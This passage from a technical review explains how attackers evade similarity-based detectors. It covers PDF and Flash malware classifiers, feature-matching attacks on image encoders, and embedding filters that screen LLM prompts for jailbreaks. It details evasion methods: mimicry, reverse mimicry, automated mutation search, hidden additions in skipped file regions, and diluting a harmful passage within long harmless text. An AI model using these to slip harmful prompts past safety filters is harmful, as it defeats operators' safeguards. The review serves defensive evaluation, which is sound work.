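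The item may instead overlap with harmless data, meaning that it has the same measurements as ordinary files. Retraining can't fix this, just as no choice of stored examples could separate the email asking for a bank password from the one about lunch.

Maiorca and colleagues express this as a sum. Let $E$ be a detector's error on ordinary data and $E_a$ its error after the attacker has altered the malicious items. Let $f^*$ be the best possible detector for the ordinary data and $f'$ the best for the altered data. Then

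$$E_a(f^*) - E(f^*) = \big[E_a(f') - E(f^*)\big] + \big[E_a(f^*) - E_a(f')\big].$$

The first bracket, called feature vulnerability, is the extra error that remains even after the best retraining. The second, called learning vulnerability, is the extra error that retraining can remove. Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% normally and 50% under attack, and the best detector for the attacked data would have an error rate of 12%. Retraining could remove 38 of the 48 percentage points of extra error, and the other 10 come from the measurements.

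They tested this on files for Adobe Flash, a format then common for web animations and games. Their detector, FlashBuster, used the 50 most useful counts of file components and calls to Flash's built-in functions. The data included 2,209 malicious and 4,426 benign files, and the attacker could again only add content. Instead of using the mimicry term, they ran the descent twice, once from the malicious file and once from a benign sample adjusted to satisfy the attacker's constraints.

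With false positives at 5%, all the SVMs missed every attack after 100 additions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, still caught 40%, but the attacker had prepared those files against an SVM surrogate, so a more direct attack might have evaded the forest more often. Retraining on 3,000 altered samples helped little against an attacker who then adapted to the retrained detector. Retraining did help against new malware whose makers had not targeted FlashBuster. Trained only on malware from before 2016, the RBF version caught 70% of the 2016 samples, and retraining raised this to 85%.

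Maiorca and colleagues measured the overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 when two distributions do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Half the coefficient is an upper bound on the error of the best possible detector. The table shows how much the attack raised that bound.

| Detector under attack | 50 additions | 100 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Retrained | 0.081 | 0.131 |

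Retraining the detector forced the attacker closer to the harmless files, as one would expect if retraining closes blind spots. The figures are weaker evidence for the paper's stronger conclusion that the altered files become indistinguishable from benign ones. Complete overlap would put the bound at 0.5, and the largest increase was 0.131. The calculation also assumes that both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction. Elsewhere in the paper, Maiorca and colleagues report that retraining hardly affected ordinary accuracy, and they attribute this to the altered samples still differing considerably from benign files. Some of the failure may therefore be due to retraining only once against an attacker who could respond.

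### Matching a representation inside a neural network

In the PDF and Flash studies, people chose what to count, and an attacker could see how each addition changed the vector. A neural network learns its own features, but these can also be imitated. In early work on image classifiers, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that a change too small for people to see could give an image nearly the same internal representation as a completely different image.

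They took a source image $I_s$, say of a car, and a guide image $I_g$, say of a dog. With $\varphi_k$ as the network's representation at layer $k$, they solved

$$\min_I \; \|\varphi_k(I) - \varphi_k(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

The constraint keeps every color value within $\delta$ of its original, where $\delta$ is usually set to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack is a form of mimicry with a single harmless sample as the target. The attacker adjusts the pixels directly, so they don't have to turn a chosen vector back into an image.

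On 100 random pairs, Caffenet, a standard classifier of the time, assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to the source's. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors in the network's representation. Sabour and colleagues also found that the altered images were not outliers among the representations of natural images near the guide. This was not true of images optimized only to receive a wrong label. An anomaly detector that stored harmless examples in this feature space would have had little basis for flagging the altered images.

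In the Flash study's terms, this is overlap rather than a blind spot, and the fault is in the map. Training may not be the cause, since the method worked almost as well on some layers of a network with random weights. Having many values to adjust may have helped the attack. Caffenet reduces about 155,000 color values, each of which an attacker can change slightly, to 4,096 numbers at the layer in question. A short prompt allows far fewer small changes, so the result does not necessarily apply to text. Even on images, the attack often failed on handwritten digits, and other networks usually did not assign the altered images to the guide's class.

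Researchers soon used the same idea against detectors of adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier err. One detector from 2019 added random noise to each image and measured how the logits changed. Logits are the scores a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. The noise tended to shift an altered image's logits back towards the true class. The method reportedly detected 99% of altered images at a false positive rate of 1%.

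Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, defeated the detector with a logit mimicry attack. They averaged the logits of harmless images of the target class, with and without noise, and altered each attack image until its logits matched both averages. The detector then flagged at most 2.2% of the attack images, compared with 5% of harmless ones.

They then trained a new detector on the disguised images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker took the new detector into account. After 25 rounds of attack and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry attacks and 2.9% of those adapted to it. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits can't be used to detect adversarial images. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and one set of small images, but it had independent support. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example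 Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the same method's detection rate to 0% by matching the logits of a single harmless image and allowing for the noise.

Tramèr and colleagues also explain that matching is so effective because, if two items have the same representation at some layer, every later calculation gives the same result for both. One defense they studied combined three networks, four scoring terms and a separate detector. Its version for color photographs took an earlier network's features as input, so they matched those features and evaded the whole defense in every case. By the same reasoning, a more elaborate rule for comparing embeddings doesn't help once an attacker has matched the embedding itself.

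### Encoders that are harder to fool

These results date from 2016 to 2020 and concern networks with ordinary training. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly alters each image in the most damaging way within a small limit and trains the network to answer correctly anyway. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, repeated the matching experiment on networks trained this way. They could not bring an image's representation close to the target's while keeping the image close to its source. When they removed the limit on changes, the image came to look like the target. For these networks, similar representations seemed to require similar content.

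In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested the idea on six image encoders that are closer to those in embedding filters. One was CLIP, which was trained contrastively to place images near texts that describe them. They altered images to raise their cosine similarity to the name of a chosen object. An independent classifier then measured how much evidence of that object had appeared in the image, compared with 16 other objects picked at random. An even blend of an image and a real picture of the object scored about 5.4 on this scale. The table gives the results for three encoders when each color value could change by up to a quarter of its range, a large and visible change.

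| Encoder | Cosine similarity to the target | Independent evidence | Target among the classifier's top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.49 | 0.8 | 1.3% |
| FARE (adversarially trained) | 0.38 | 3.4 | 19.0% |
| TeCoA (adversarially trained) | 0.32 | 5.2 | 29.3% |

Ordinary CLIP gave the highest similarity to images that contained almost nothing of the target. A stronger attack raised its similarity to 0.63 but produced no more evidence of the target. In the adversarially trained encoders, images whose similarity rose more also tended to show more of the object, though the correlation was modest (0.24 to 0.51). No encoder's average reached the 5.4 of the half-and-half blend. Yang and Zhou compared encoders that other groups had released, which may differ in more than adversarial training, but the direction agrees with Engstrom's result. If a filter's encoder behaved like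 the adversarially trained ones, an attacker would have to add real harmless content to move an item towards harmless examples, and might lose some of the harm in doing so.

Researchers also still build detectors on ordinary encoders. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes one that compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed set of prompts. It relies on the observation that even small adversarial changes shift the image's embedding. The paper demonstrates this shift with a simple attack that aims to fool a classifier and does not try to preserve the CLIP embedding. An attacker who also matched the embedding of a harmless image, as Sabour's group did, might remove the shift.

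Adversarially trained encoders can perform worse when there is no attacker. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested image encoders on natural variations in what pictures show and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the ordinary one in most cases. A developer who adopts such an encoder to make mimicry harder may therefore get a filter that makes more mistakes on everyday input.

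## Turning a feature vector back into a working file

An attacker who has found a feature vector that looks harmless still needs a file that has those features and does damage when opened. Building one is often hard for programs and documents, unlike images, so an attack that succeeds on the feature vector can fail when the attacker tries to build the file.

### The inverse-mapping problem

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difficulty formally. Let $z$ be a malicious file and $x = \varphi(z)$ its feature vector. An attack such as gradient descent yields a change $\delta$ that would move the vector to $x + \delta$, where the detector lets it through. The inverse-mapping problem is to find a working file $z'$ such that

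$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta.$$

There may be no file that matches a given feature vector. For example, no file has a negative size, and no author's name has zero length but contains two letters. If several files share the vector, some of them may no longer work. The attacker also usually can't calculate a file from the vector. A count of keywords doesn't vary smoothly with the bytes of a file, so the gradient shows which count to raise but not which bytes to edit.

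Editing a real file to change one feature tends to change others. An attacker who adds a function call to a program, for example, must also supply its arguments and import its library. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so the edited file's feature vector is $x + \delta + \eta$.

Suppose a detector computes the score $g = 5 - 2f + s$, where $f$ is the number of fonts in a file and $s$ is its size in units of 100 kilobytes, and flags any file that scores zero or more. A malicious file with no fonts and a size of 1 scores 6. If the attacker changes only the feature vector, raising $f$ to 4 and leaving $s$ at 1, the score falls to −2. But if each font adds 100 kilobytes, the real file with four fonts has a size of 5 and scores 2, so the detector flags it. The attacker needs seven fonts to evade the detector. If each font added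 200 kilobytes, no number of fonts would lower the real file's score, even though the vector with $f$ raised to 4 would still score −2.

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an attack on real objects has to meet four requirements. The attacker needs edits that software can make automatically, and the edited object must still do its harm, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive the defender's cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs. They prove that an attack in feature space is necessary for such an attack to exist, and that it is sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted change to the vector exactly. Image attacks meet that condition, but attacks on software generally don't.

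Papers disagree about how much protection this gives. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the problem usually prevents gradient attacks from producing real network traffic, and that published attacks on such detectors were not tested to see whether the altered traffic still does harm. *PAD* (2023), a paper on Android malware, reports that side effects did not notably weaken the attacks in preliminary experiments. The difference may be due to the features. The Android detector mostly records whether a component is present, and an attacker can add one component without disturbing many others, whereas network measurements such as totals and averages all depend on the same packets.

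Embedding filters probably resemble the network case more, since changing one word can alter every number in the vector. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) describes the same obstacle for neural networks that compare pieces of program code. An attacker targeting those networks has to accept code whose vector is only close to the target vector.

### PDFrate and its dependent features

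*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) studied this problem on PDFrate, a public online service that scored PDF files for malware. PDFrate measured 202 features of each file, including its size, its number of fonts and images, the kinds of characters in the author's name and the positions of certain keywords. The score was the share of trees, in a random forest of 1,000, that classified the file as malicious. PDFrate's developers had trained the forest on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files from Contagio, a collection that anyone could download.

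The developers had also described 135 of the features in a technical report. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those 135 in Mimicus, a program that was both a partial copy of PDFrate and a tool for editing files. Mimicus could set 35 features freely, mostly dates and character counts in the file's metadata. It could only increase another 33, mostly counts of objects. The attackers could therefore change a third of the features PDFrate measured.

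Even these features were hard to control separately. Adding a letter to the author's name makes the name longer and the file larger, which shifts the relative position of every keyword. The table shows part of what happened to one malicious file when Šrndić and Laskov attacked it with gradient descent.

| Feature | Original file | Vector the attack asked for | File that Mimicus built |
|---|---|---|---|
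| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Markers for the end of an object | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Relative position of first form | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The vector was impossible in several ways. It gave the author's name a length of zero but also 11 characters: two lowercase letters, one capital, three digits and five others. The number of JavaScript keywords stayed at 3 because Mimicus could add keywords but not remove them. The first form did not move, but the file grew almost tenfold, so the form's relative position fell to about a tenth of its old value.

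Šrndić and Laskov converted the features one at a time and skipped impossible values, without trying to work out these dependencies in advance. They hoped the finished file would be close enough to the intended feature vector, and it usually was.

Another attack did much worse on real files than on feature vectors. PDFrate's developers had tested their detector by changing only the vectors, overwriting the most important features with random values typical of harmless files, and this severely reduced its accuracy. When Šrndić and Laskov built actual files for this attack, it had almost no effect. Mimicus could change only five of the ten most important features, and each change disturbed others. Tests on vectors alone can make an attack look much stronger than it is.

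### How much the attacker knows

Šrndić and Laskov sort attackers by how much they know about a detector's features (F), training data (T) and classifier (C), which includes the learning algorithm and its settings. Knowledge of each is either high or low, which gives eight combinations. High knowledge is enough to give the attacker a substantial advantage, but it need not be complete. Šrndić and Laskov tested the four combinations in which the attacker knows the features, because they knew of no technique for an attacker who doesn't.

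They used two attacks. In the mimicry attack, they copied as many values as possible from a harmless file into the malicious one. They did this with 30 harmless files, scored the 30 results on their own copy of the detector and submitted only the best. The other attack was gradient descent with the density term of Biggio and colleagues. PDFrate is a forest of decision trees and has no gradient, so they ran this attack against a surrogate SVM and sent the finished files to PDFrate.

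The attacks started from 100 malicious files that were already in PDFrate's training data, which should have made them harder to disguise. PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. The table shows the median score after the more successful attack in each case.

| Scenario | What the attacker knows well | Attack | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Features | Gradient descent | about 33% |
| FC | Features and classifier | Mimicry (the only one tried) | 37% |
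| FT | Features and training data | Gradient descent | 29% |
| FTC | All three | Mimicry | 28% |

At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files in every row would have passed. Knowing the training data and the classifier as well as the features lowered the best median by only about five percentage points.

In scenario F, Šrndić and Laskov trained the surrogate on files they had collected themselves, and it classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly. Even before the attack changed any files, the surrogate misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious ones as harmless. Attacks built with this poor surrogate still brought the median down to about 33%, so keeping the training data and the algorithm secret would have protected PDFrate very little. The features were the most important thing to keep secret, and the equivalent in an embedding filter is which embedding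 model the developer uses.

Knowing the training data helped the attackers predict PDFrate's scores. When they trained a copy of its random forest on their own files, the disguised files got a median score of 18% from the copy and 37% from PDFrate. When they trained the copy on the Contagio files, which PDFrate was trained on, the medians were 29% from the copy and 28% from PDFrate. This accuracy would help an attacker who gets only one try much more than one who can try many files.

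### The semantic gap

Šrndić and Laskov could add hundreds of objects to a malicious file without breaking it because PDFrate and PDF readers process files differently, a mismatch known as a semantic gap. PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes from beginning to end for certain patterns. A PDF reader starts at the end, finds an index of the file's objects and jumps to the ones the index lists. Content that the index leaves out has no effect on the reader, but PDFrate counted it.

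The attackers put all their additions in a part of the file that PDF readers skip, so they never had to touch the malicious part. They checked the method with two readers. They also sent every file to Wepawet, a malware analysis service, before and after the change, and it found that the exploit still worked.

The method does badly on one of the four requirements, surviving cleaning. Šrndić and Laskov admit that anyone who knows what to look for can trivially find the additions, and a detector that used the index as PDF readers do would ignore them. PDFrate thus had two weaknesses. It processed files differently from a PDF reader, and it relied on features that harmless content can imitate. Fixing the first would leave the second in place. Šrndić and Laskov believed that an attacker could make the same changes in the part of the file that PDF readers use, with more risk of breaking the file,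 but they didn't try it.

Closing every gap of this kind is difficult. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019), a survey of attacks with PDF files, describes 2016 work by Carmony and colleagues, who found ways to exploit every parser (the component that takes a file apart) that they examined in PDF detectors. According to the survey, none of these parsers implements the whole PDF specification. An embedding filter can also have a semantic gap if it and the language model behind it process the same text differently.

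### Reverse mimicry

The attacks on PDFrate start from a malicious file and make it resemble harmless ones. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced the opposite approach, called reverse mimicry. The attacker inserts a small harmful part into a harmless file. The file starts inside the acceptance set, and the attack succeeds if the insertion is too small to push it out. The attacker has no target vector to turn back into a file and doesn't need to know the detector's features.

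Maiorca and colleagues' survey gives detection rates from an experiment that Maiorca and Biggio (2017) describe in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*. They hid a malicious PDF file, a Windows program, or malicious JavaScript code in harmless PDF files, with 500 files for each kind of content. PDFrate and Hidost, another detector, classify a file by its structure, while PJScan analyzes only its JavaScript.

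| Detector | Hidden PDF file | Hidden program | Hidden JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 1.2% | 95.2% | 28.8% |
| Hidost | 1.0% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| PJScan | 3.0% | 1.0% | 87.7% |

Each detector caught the content that left traces in its own features. A hidden program adds telltale keywords to the structure, so PDFrate caught nearly all files containing one, but PJScan caught almost none because the attack needs no JavaScript. All three detectors missed nearly every hidden PDF file. A fourth, Slayer NEO, caught about 95% of the hidden PDFs because it extracts embedded files and classifies them separately, so the harmless surroundings don't affect the result.

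Something similar could happen with text. Many embedding models average over all the tokens, so a short harmful passage may hardly move the vector of a long harmless document. By analogy with Slayer NEO, a filter might do better if it embedded each passage separately.

The table probably makes the attacks look somewhat more effective than they were, because a file that gets past the detector but no longer works is not a successful attack. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) ran 500 published reverse-mimicry files with hidden JavaScript in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine, and observed malicious behavior in only 376. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes moving many different malicious parts into a harmless file. Some of these parts stopped working because they depended on objects left behind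 in the original, and 250 working files remained. The JavaScript column also covers less variety than 500 files suggest, since Maiorca and Biggio put the same code into all of them.

Pierazzi and colleagues handled such dependencies in an attack on Android malware detectors. They cut pieces of code out of harmless apps, together with the other code each piece needed, and inserted them into malicious apps. Because the pieces came from real apps, the attackers knew that working code with the desired features existed. The attack assumed full knowledge of the detector and drew on a collection of 170,000 apps. It produced thousands of apps that evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a version hardened against evasion. Each app took a few minutes on average. For this kind of software, at least, the inverse-mapping problem only slowed the attackers down.

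### The evasion of Hidost

Hidost had seemed much harder to evade than PDFrate. The objects in a PDF file form a tree, and *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) used the paths through this tree as features. One path might lead from the file's root to its pages and then to their contents. The version of Hidost that later researchers attacked recorded which of 6,087 common paths a file contained. It then scored the file with an RBF SVM, which compares the file with training files of both classes, much as a two-sided filter does.

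Šrndić and Laskov argued that an attacker can't easily remove the paths that give a file away, because the malware may stop working, and that adding harmless paths doesn't always help. They tested Hidost with several attacks that added content. The number of malicious files it missed rose from 28 to 30 out of 5,000 under what they considered the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". They had no rigorous explanation but guessed that a complex, hard-to-invert transformation separated the structure an attacker controls from the quantities the classifier uses. A developer could make the same argument for an embedding filter.

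Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, evaded Hidost without inverting anything. They changed real files at random and kept the changes that worked, a method known as genetic programming:

1. The program makes 48 variants of a malicious file by deleting, inserting or replacing objects at random. The new objects come from three harmless PDF files.
2. It opens each variant in a real PDF reader inside a sandbox and checks whether the malware still contacts the same internet addresses.
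3. It asks the detector to score each variant.
4. It replaces broken variants with the original file or with the best variant found so far, favors those with better scores, and changes them again, for up to 20 rounds.

Successful sequences of changes also served as starting points for other files. Side effects did not matter, because the program scored each finished file as it was.

The search evaded both Hidost and the Mimicus copy of PDFrate for all 500 malicious files in the test. On one ordinary desktop computer, it took about two days for Hidost (5 minutes per file) and six for Mimicus (16 minutes per file). The results for Hidost depended almost entirely on the attack.

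| Attack on Hidost | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|
| None | 28 of 5,000 (0.56%) |
| Mimicry attack by its designers | 30 of 5,000 (0.60%) |
| Automated search | 500 of 500 (100%) |

Inserting a single page was enough for 155 of the 500 files to evade Mimicus. In one example, inserting several pages lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.43, mainly because the number of fonts rose from 0 to 70. People who write PDF malware rarely include text, so fonts had become a sign of a harmless file, although malware works just as well with them.

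Xu and colleagues gave their attacker considerable advantages. The program could submit an unlimited number of files and received the exact score each time. They acknowledge that hiding the scores or adding noise to them might make the search infeasible. They also chose the 500 files from a collection of 10,980, keeping only those that worked in their sandbox and that both detectors initially caught. This selection probably did not make evasion easier, but it showed that even before any attack, Hidost caught only 502 of the 1,384 distinct files that still worked after the preparatory steps. Its 0.56% miss rate evidently held only for malware like that in its designers' own test.

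The attack by Hidost's designers had also missed evasions that its own rules allowed. The designers had assumed that an attacker could add content but not remove it. Most of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost both added and removed content, but 761 only added it.

Testing a detector with attacks made for another can be just as misleading. Variants made to evade Hidost also evaded Mimicus for 388 of the 500 original files, but variants made to evade Mimicus also evaded Hidost for only two. Tested only on the variants that evaded Mimicus, Hidost would have seemed to stop the attack for 99.6% of the original files. PDFrate's retraining defense also seemed stronger than it was, because it worked only against the attack it was designed to stop.

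A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, particularly if the attack could not adapt to that detector. Xu and colleagues warn that a skilled person might still evade a detector that survives their own search. Catching every output of one paraphrasing program is similarly weak evidence that an embedding filter is robust. A stronger test would let the attacker see the filter's responses, rewrite the text accordingly and check after each rewrite that the harmful meaning remains.

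## How embedding filters screen prompts and completions

An embedding filter splits a text into pieces, computes an embedding for each piece, compares the embeddings with what it has stored, applies a threshold to the resulting score, and blocks the text or passes it on. The comparison step determines whether the filter is a blocklist or two-sided, but the other steps also affect what it can catch.

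### From text to verdict

The developer first has to choose which text the filter will check. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes a filter for a commercial gateway, software that companies place between their applications and a language model. By default, the filter checks only the user's latest message, but an administrator can add earlier turns and messages from other roles. Some filters also clean the text before checking it. For example, Reflex-Guard looks for passages in a common encoding and decodes them, which takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

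Splitting matters because embedding models have a maximum input length. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which several filters use, ignores everything after the first 256 tokens. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tried cutting long prompts into windows of about 256 tokens, with an overlap of 64 so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one window. A 1,000-token prompt gives five windows. The filter scores each window and averages the two highest scores, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd window than taking the maximum. But the average can also hide a single harmful window. If one window scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the prompt scores 0.5.

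In Ronchetti's test, windows raised the embeddings' AUC only from 0.847 to 0.853 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens from Aegis 2.0, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. A smaller embedding model that read only the first 256 tokens reached 0.894. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, so the first, middle and last windows each gave an AUC between 0.81 and 0.88 alone. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well windows would catch a short harmful passage inside a long harmless document, the textual counterpart of reverse mimicry.

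A filter can do more than refuse when it flags a message. The filter in LMQL's programming guide *Defending Against Prompt Injections* replaces the message with an instruction to decline, so the language model never receives the original. Kong's filter returns an error by default, but it also has a log-only mode that lets administrators look for false positives before they start blocking. The developer must also decide what happens when the filter fails. According to NVIDIA, jailbreak detection in its NeMo Guardrails software "fails open", so a prompt goes through if the detector is unreachable.

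A filter for completions works the same way but has to wait for the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total delay with a filter at each end as

$$L = T_{\text{prompt}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{response}} + 2T_{\text{net}},$$

where the first three terms are the running times of the prompt filter, the language model and the response filter, and $T_{\text{net}}$ is the network delay for reaching one filter. Two filters that take 50 ms each, with a network delay of 20 ms, would add 140 ms to every reply.

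### Four ways to compare

| Variant | What the filter keeps | When it flags a text | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest disallowed example | Embeddings of disallowed texts | The most similar one is similar enough | Blocklist |
| Distance to a centroid | The average embedding of disallowed texts | The text is close enough to the average | Blocklist, or two-sided if the filter also keeps an average for harmless texts |
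| Vote among neighbours | Labelled embeddings of harmful and harmless texts | Enough of the nearest examples are harmful | Two-sided |
| Small classifier | Weights or decision trees fitted to both classes | The estimated probability of harm is high enough | Trained on both classes, with no stored examples |

The very simple blocklist in LMQL's guide stores five sentences that ask a chatbot for a secret and flags any message whose cosine similarity to one of them exceeds 0.7. Kong's filter works similarly with a list of denied prompts. The entries can also be descriptions of topics, as in Kong's *Only deny messages about a specific topic*, where one entry covers unauthorised hacking. Topic entries work only if the embedding model places a request close to a description of its subject.

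An administrator can also give Kong's filter a list of allowed prompts. The filter then checks each message against the blocklist and the allowlist in sequence, and accepts it only if it matches nothing on the first and something on the second. Unlike a two-sided filter, it rejects a message that is far from both lists, so an attacker has to use mimicry. However, an allowlist suits only applications with a narrow purpose, since a general assistant receives harmless requests on every subject.

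A centroid is the average of a group of embeddings. It reduces the stored examples to one point, which saves time but loses detail. Suppose two disallowed texts point at 0 and 80 degrees, so their centroid points at 40 degrees. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, or about 37 degrees, the filter misses both texts but flags a text at 40 degrees that resembles neither. A separate centroid for each topic reduces the problem. Some filters also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the examples spread in each direction.

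*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* applies a related idea to hidden activations, the vectors a language model computes while it processes a prompt. It uses prototypes, or representative points, at several of the model's layers. The model produces the activations anyway, so the filter adds very little computation.

A vote needs labelled examples of both kinds. In the version Ronchetti describes, the filter finds the $k$ nearest examples and computes

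$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(x, x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. Closer examples count for more. Suppose the three nearest examples are a harmful one with a cosine of 0.8 and two harmless ones with cosines of 0.75 and 0.6. Their weights are 5, 4 and 2.5, so the score is $5 / 11.5 = 0.43$, compared with 0.33 if every vote counted equally.

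The fourth variant uses examples only during training. Logistic regression, for instance, multiplies each number in the embedding $e$ by a learned weight, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}}.$$

(The $e$ at the base of the fraction is the usual constant 2.718, and the $e$ in the exponent's brackets is the embedding.) Such a classifier is not a similarity-based detector in the strict sense, because it measures no distance to stored examples. It is nonetheless closely related to a comparison of two centroids. If $\mu_H$ is the harmful centroid and $\mu_S$ the harmless one, a text lies closer to the harmful one when

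$$2(\mu_H - \mu_S) \cdot e > \|\mu_H\|^2 - \|\mu_S\|^2.$$

This also compares a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers to a threshold. The weights come from the centroids in one case and from training in the other.

### Vector matching against trained classifiers

Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA compared votes with trained classifiers on the same data. They combined three datasets into 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, and set aside a fifth for testing. For the votes, they stored labelled embeddings in a vector database, which finds nearby vectors quickly. They tried four embedding models and several kinds of classifier.

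| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest single example | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.79 |
| Vote among ten examples | 12.6% | 4.1% | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 13.1% | 2.4% | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.83 |

Matching against the single nearest example missed the fewest jailbreaks but flagged more than three times as many harmless prompts as the random forest. Galinkin and Sablotny preferred the forest for its higher F1 score. Since the table reports each detector at only one threshold, it doesn't show that the forest is better at separating jailbreaks from harmless prompts. A stricter threshold might have given the nearest-neighbor vote a similar balance of errors.

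The forest's results also varied greatly between collections. On JailbreakHub, a set of prompts people had shared online, it missed 4% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains many objectionable prompts that are not jailbreaks, it missed 81% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard, a language model trained to detect jailbreaks, missed 19%. The forest may have done well on JailbreakHub partly because most of the training prompts came from the same research group's collection. Galinkin and Sablotny did not report how the vector database did on either set.

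The performance of a later blocklist also depended on the test data. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) compares prompts in several languages with a fixed set of English jailbreaks. The blocklist's AUC reached 0.99 on collections of standard jailbreak templates but was between 0.60 and 0.70 on more varied harmful prompts.

### Reflex-Guard and kNNGuard

Reflex-Guard feeds a 384-number embedding to one of seven classifiers. Its developers trained the classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from one source and 13,000 harmless ones from another. The table shows five of the seven at the default threshold of 0.25, with the average time per prompt on a modest graphics processor. The first two rows are gradient-boosted classifiers, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

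| Classifier | Harmful prompts missed | Alarms that were correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 4.1% | 95.2% | 70 ms |
| LightGBM | 4.2% | 95.1% | 55 ms |
| Random forest | 4.8% | 93.0% | 194 ms |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 93.6% | 53 ms |
| Vote among five examples | 14.0% | 96.3% | 89 ms |

Here the vote missed far more harmful prompts than the classifiers but raised the smallest share of false alarms, the reverse of Galinkin and Sablotny's result. Its AUC was also lower, at 0.969 against 0.990 for the best classifier. This is better evidence that training helps, because the AUC does not depend on a threshold, but logistic regression, the simplest trained classifier, came close to the best.

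Reflex-Guard's headline result combines figures from two classifiers. HistGradientBoosting caught 95.9% of harmful prompts, and LightGBM took 37.6 ms, not counting some overhead. Computing the embedding alone took 35 ms. The slowest 1% of requests took more than 280 ms with every classifier.

The accuracy figures need more caution. The paper describes a test set in which 56% of the prompts were harmful and came from sources absent from the training data. But the accuracy, precision and recall it reports for each classifier are consistent with one another only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful, which is the share in the whole collection. The figures may therefore come from a random split, with training and test prompts from the same sources. Every harmless prompt also came from a single source that supplied no harmful ones, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the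 source.

Reflex-Guard's developers also tested it on three families of disguised prompts. It caught every example from two families but none of the 60 from the third, which placed requests in an ordinary-looking context. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 reportedly caught all 60 without flagging any of 2,000 harmless prompts, none of which scored above 0.027. This fix is less believable than the failure, because it is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same classifier's precision implies that it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts at the much higher threshold of 0.25.

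Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, returned to voting but added hidden activations. Their filter stores 50 examples of each class. It takes one vote using text embeddings and another using an ordinary language model's activations at several layers, then gives more weight to the vote that is further from a tie. Mindgard, the security company that developed the filter with Lancaster University, reports in its own *kNNGuard* (2026) an average F1 score of 87.4% over six kinds of prompt and output, at 47 ms per prompt. The false positive and false negative rates added up to 26.3%. The filter did best at deciding whether a text was on topic, with F1 scores of 95% to 99%, and did worse on jailbreaks and other attacks.

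Ronchetti's audit was less favourable. With two small language models, the combined filter had an average AUC of 0.78 on short prompts from Aegis 2.0 and 0.72 on long ones. The activations caused most of the decline, because their typical values change with prompt length and all the stored examples were short. Using a separate set of long examples raised the AUC on long prompts to 0.89. The filter may therefore lose much of its accuracy without any attack if users begin to send longer texts and the developer does not update the stored examples.

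### Retrieval-based moderation

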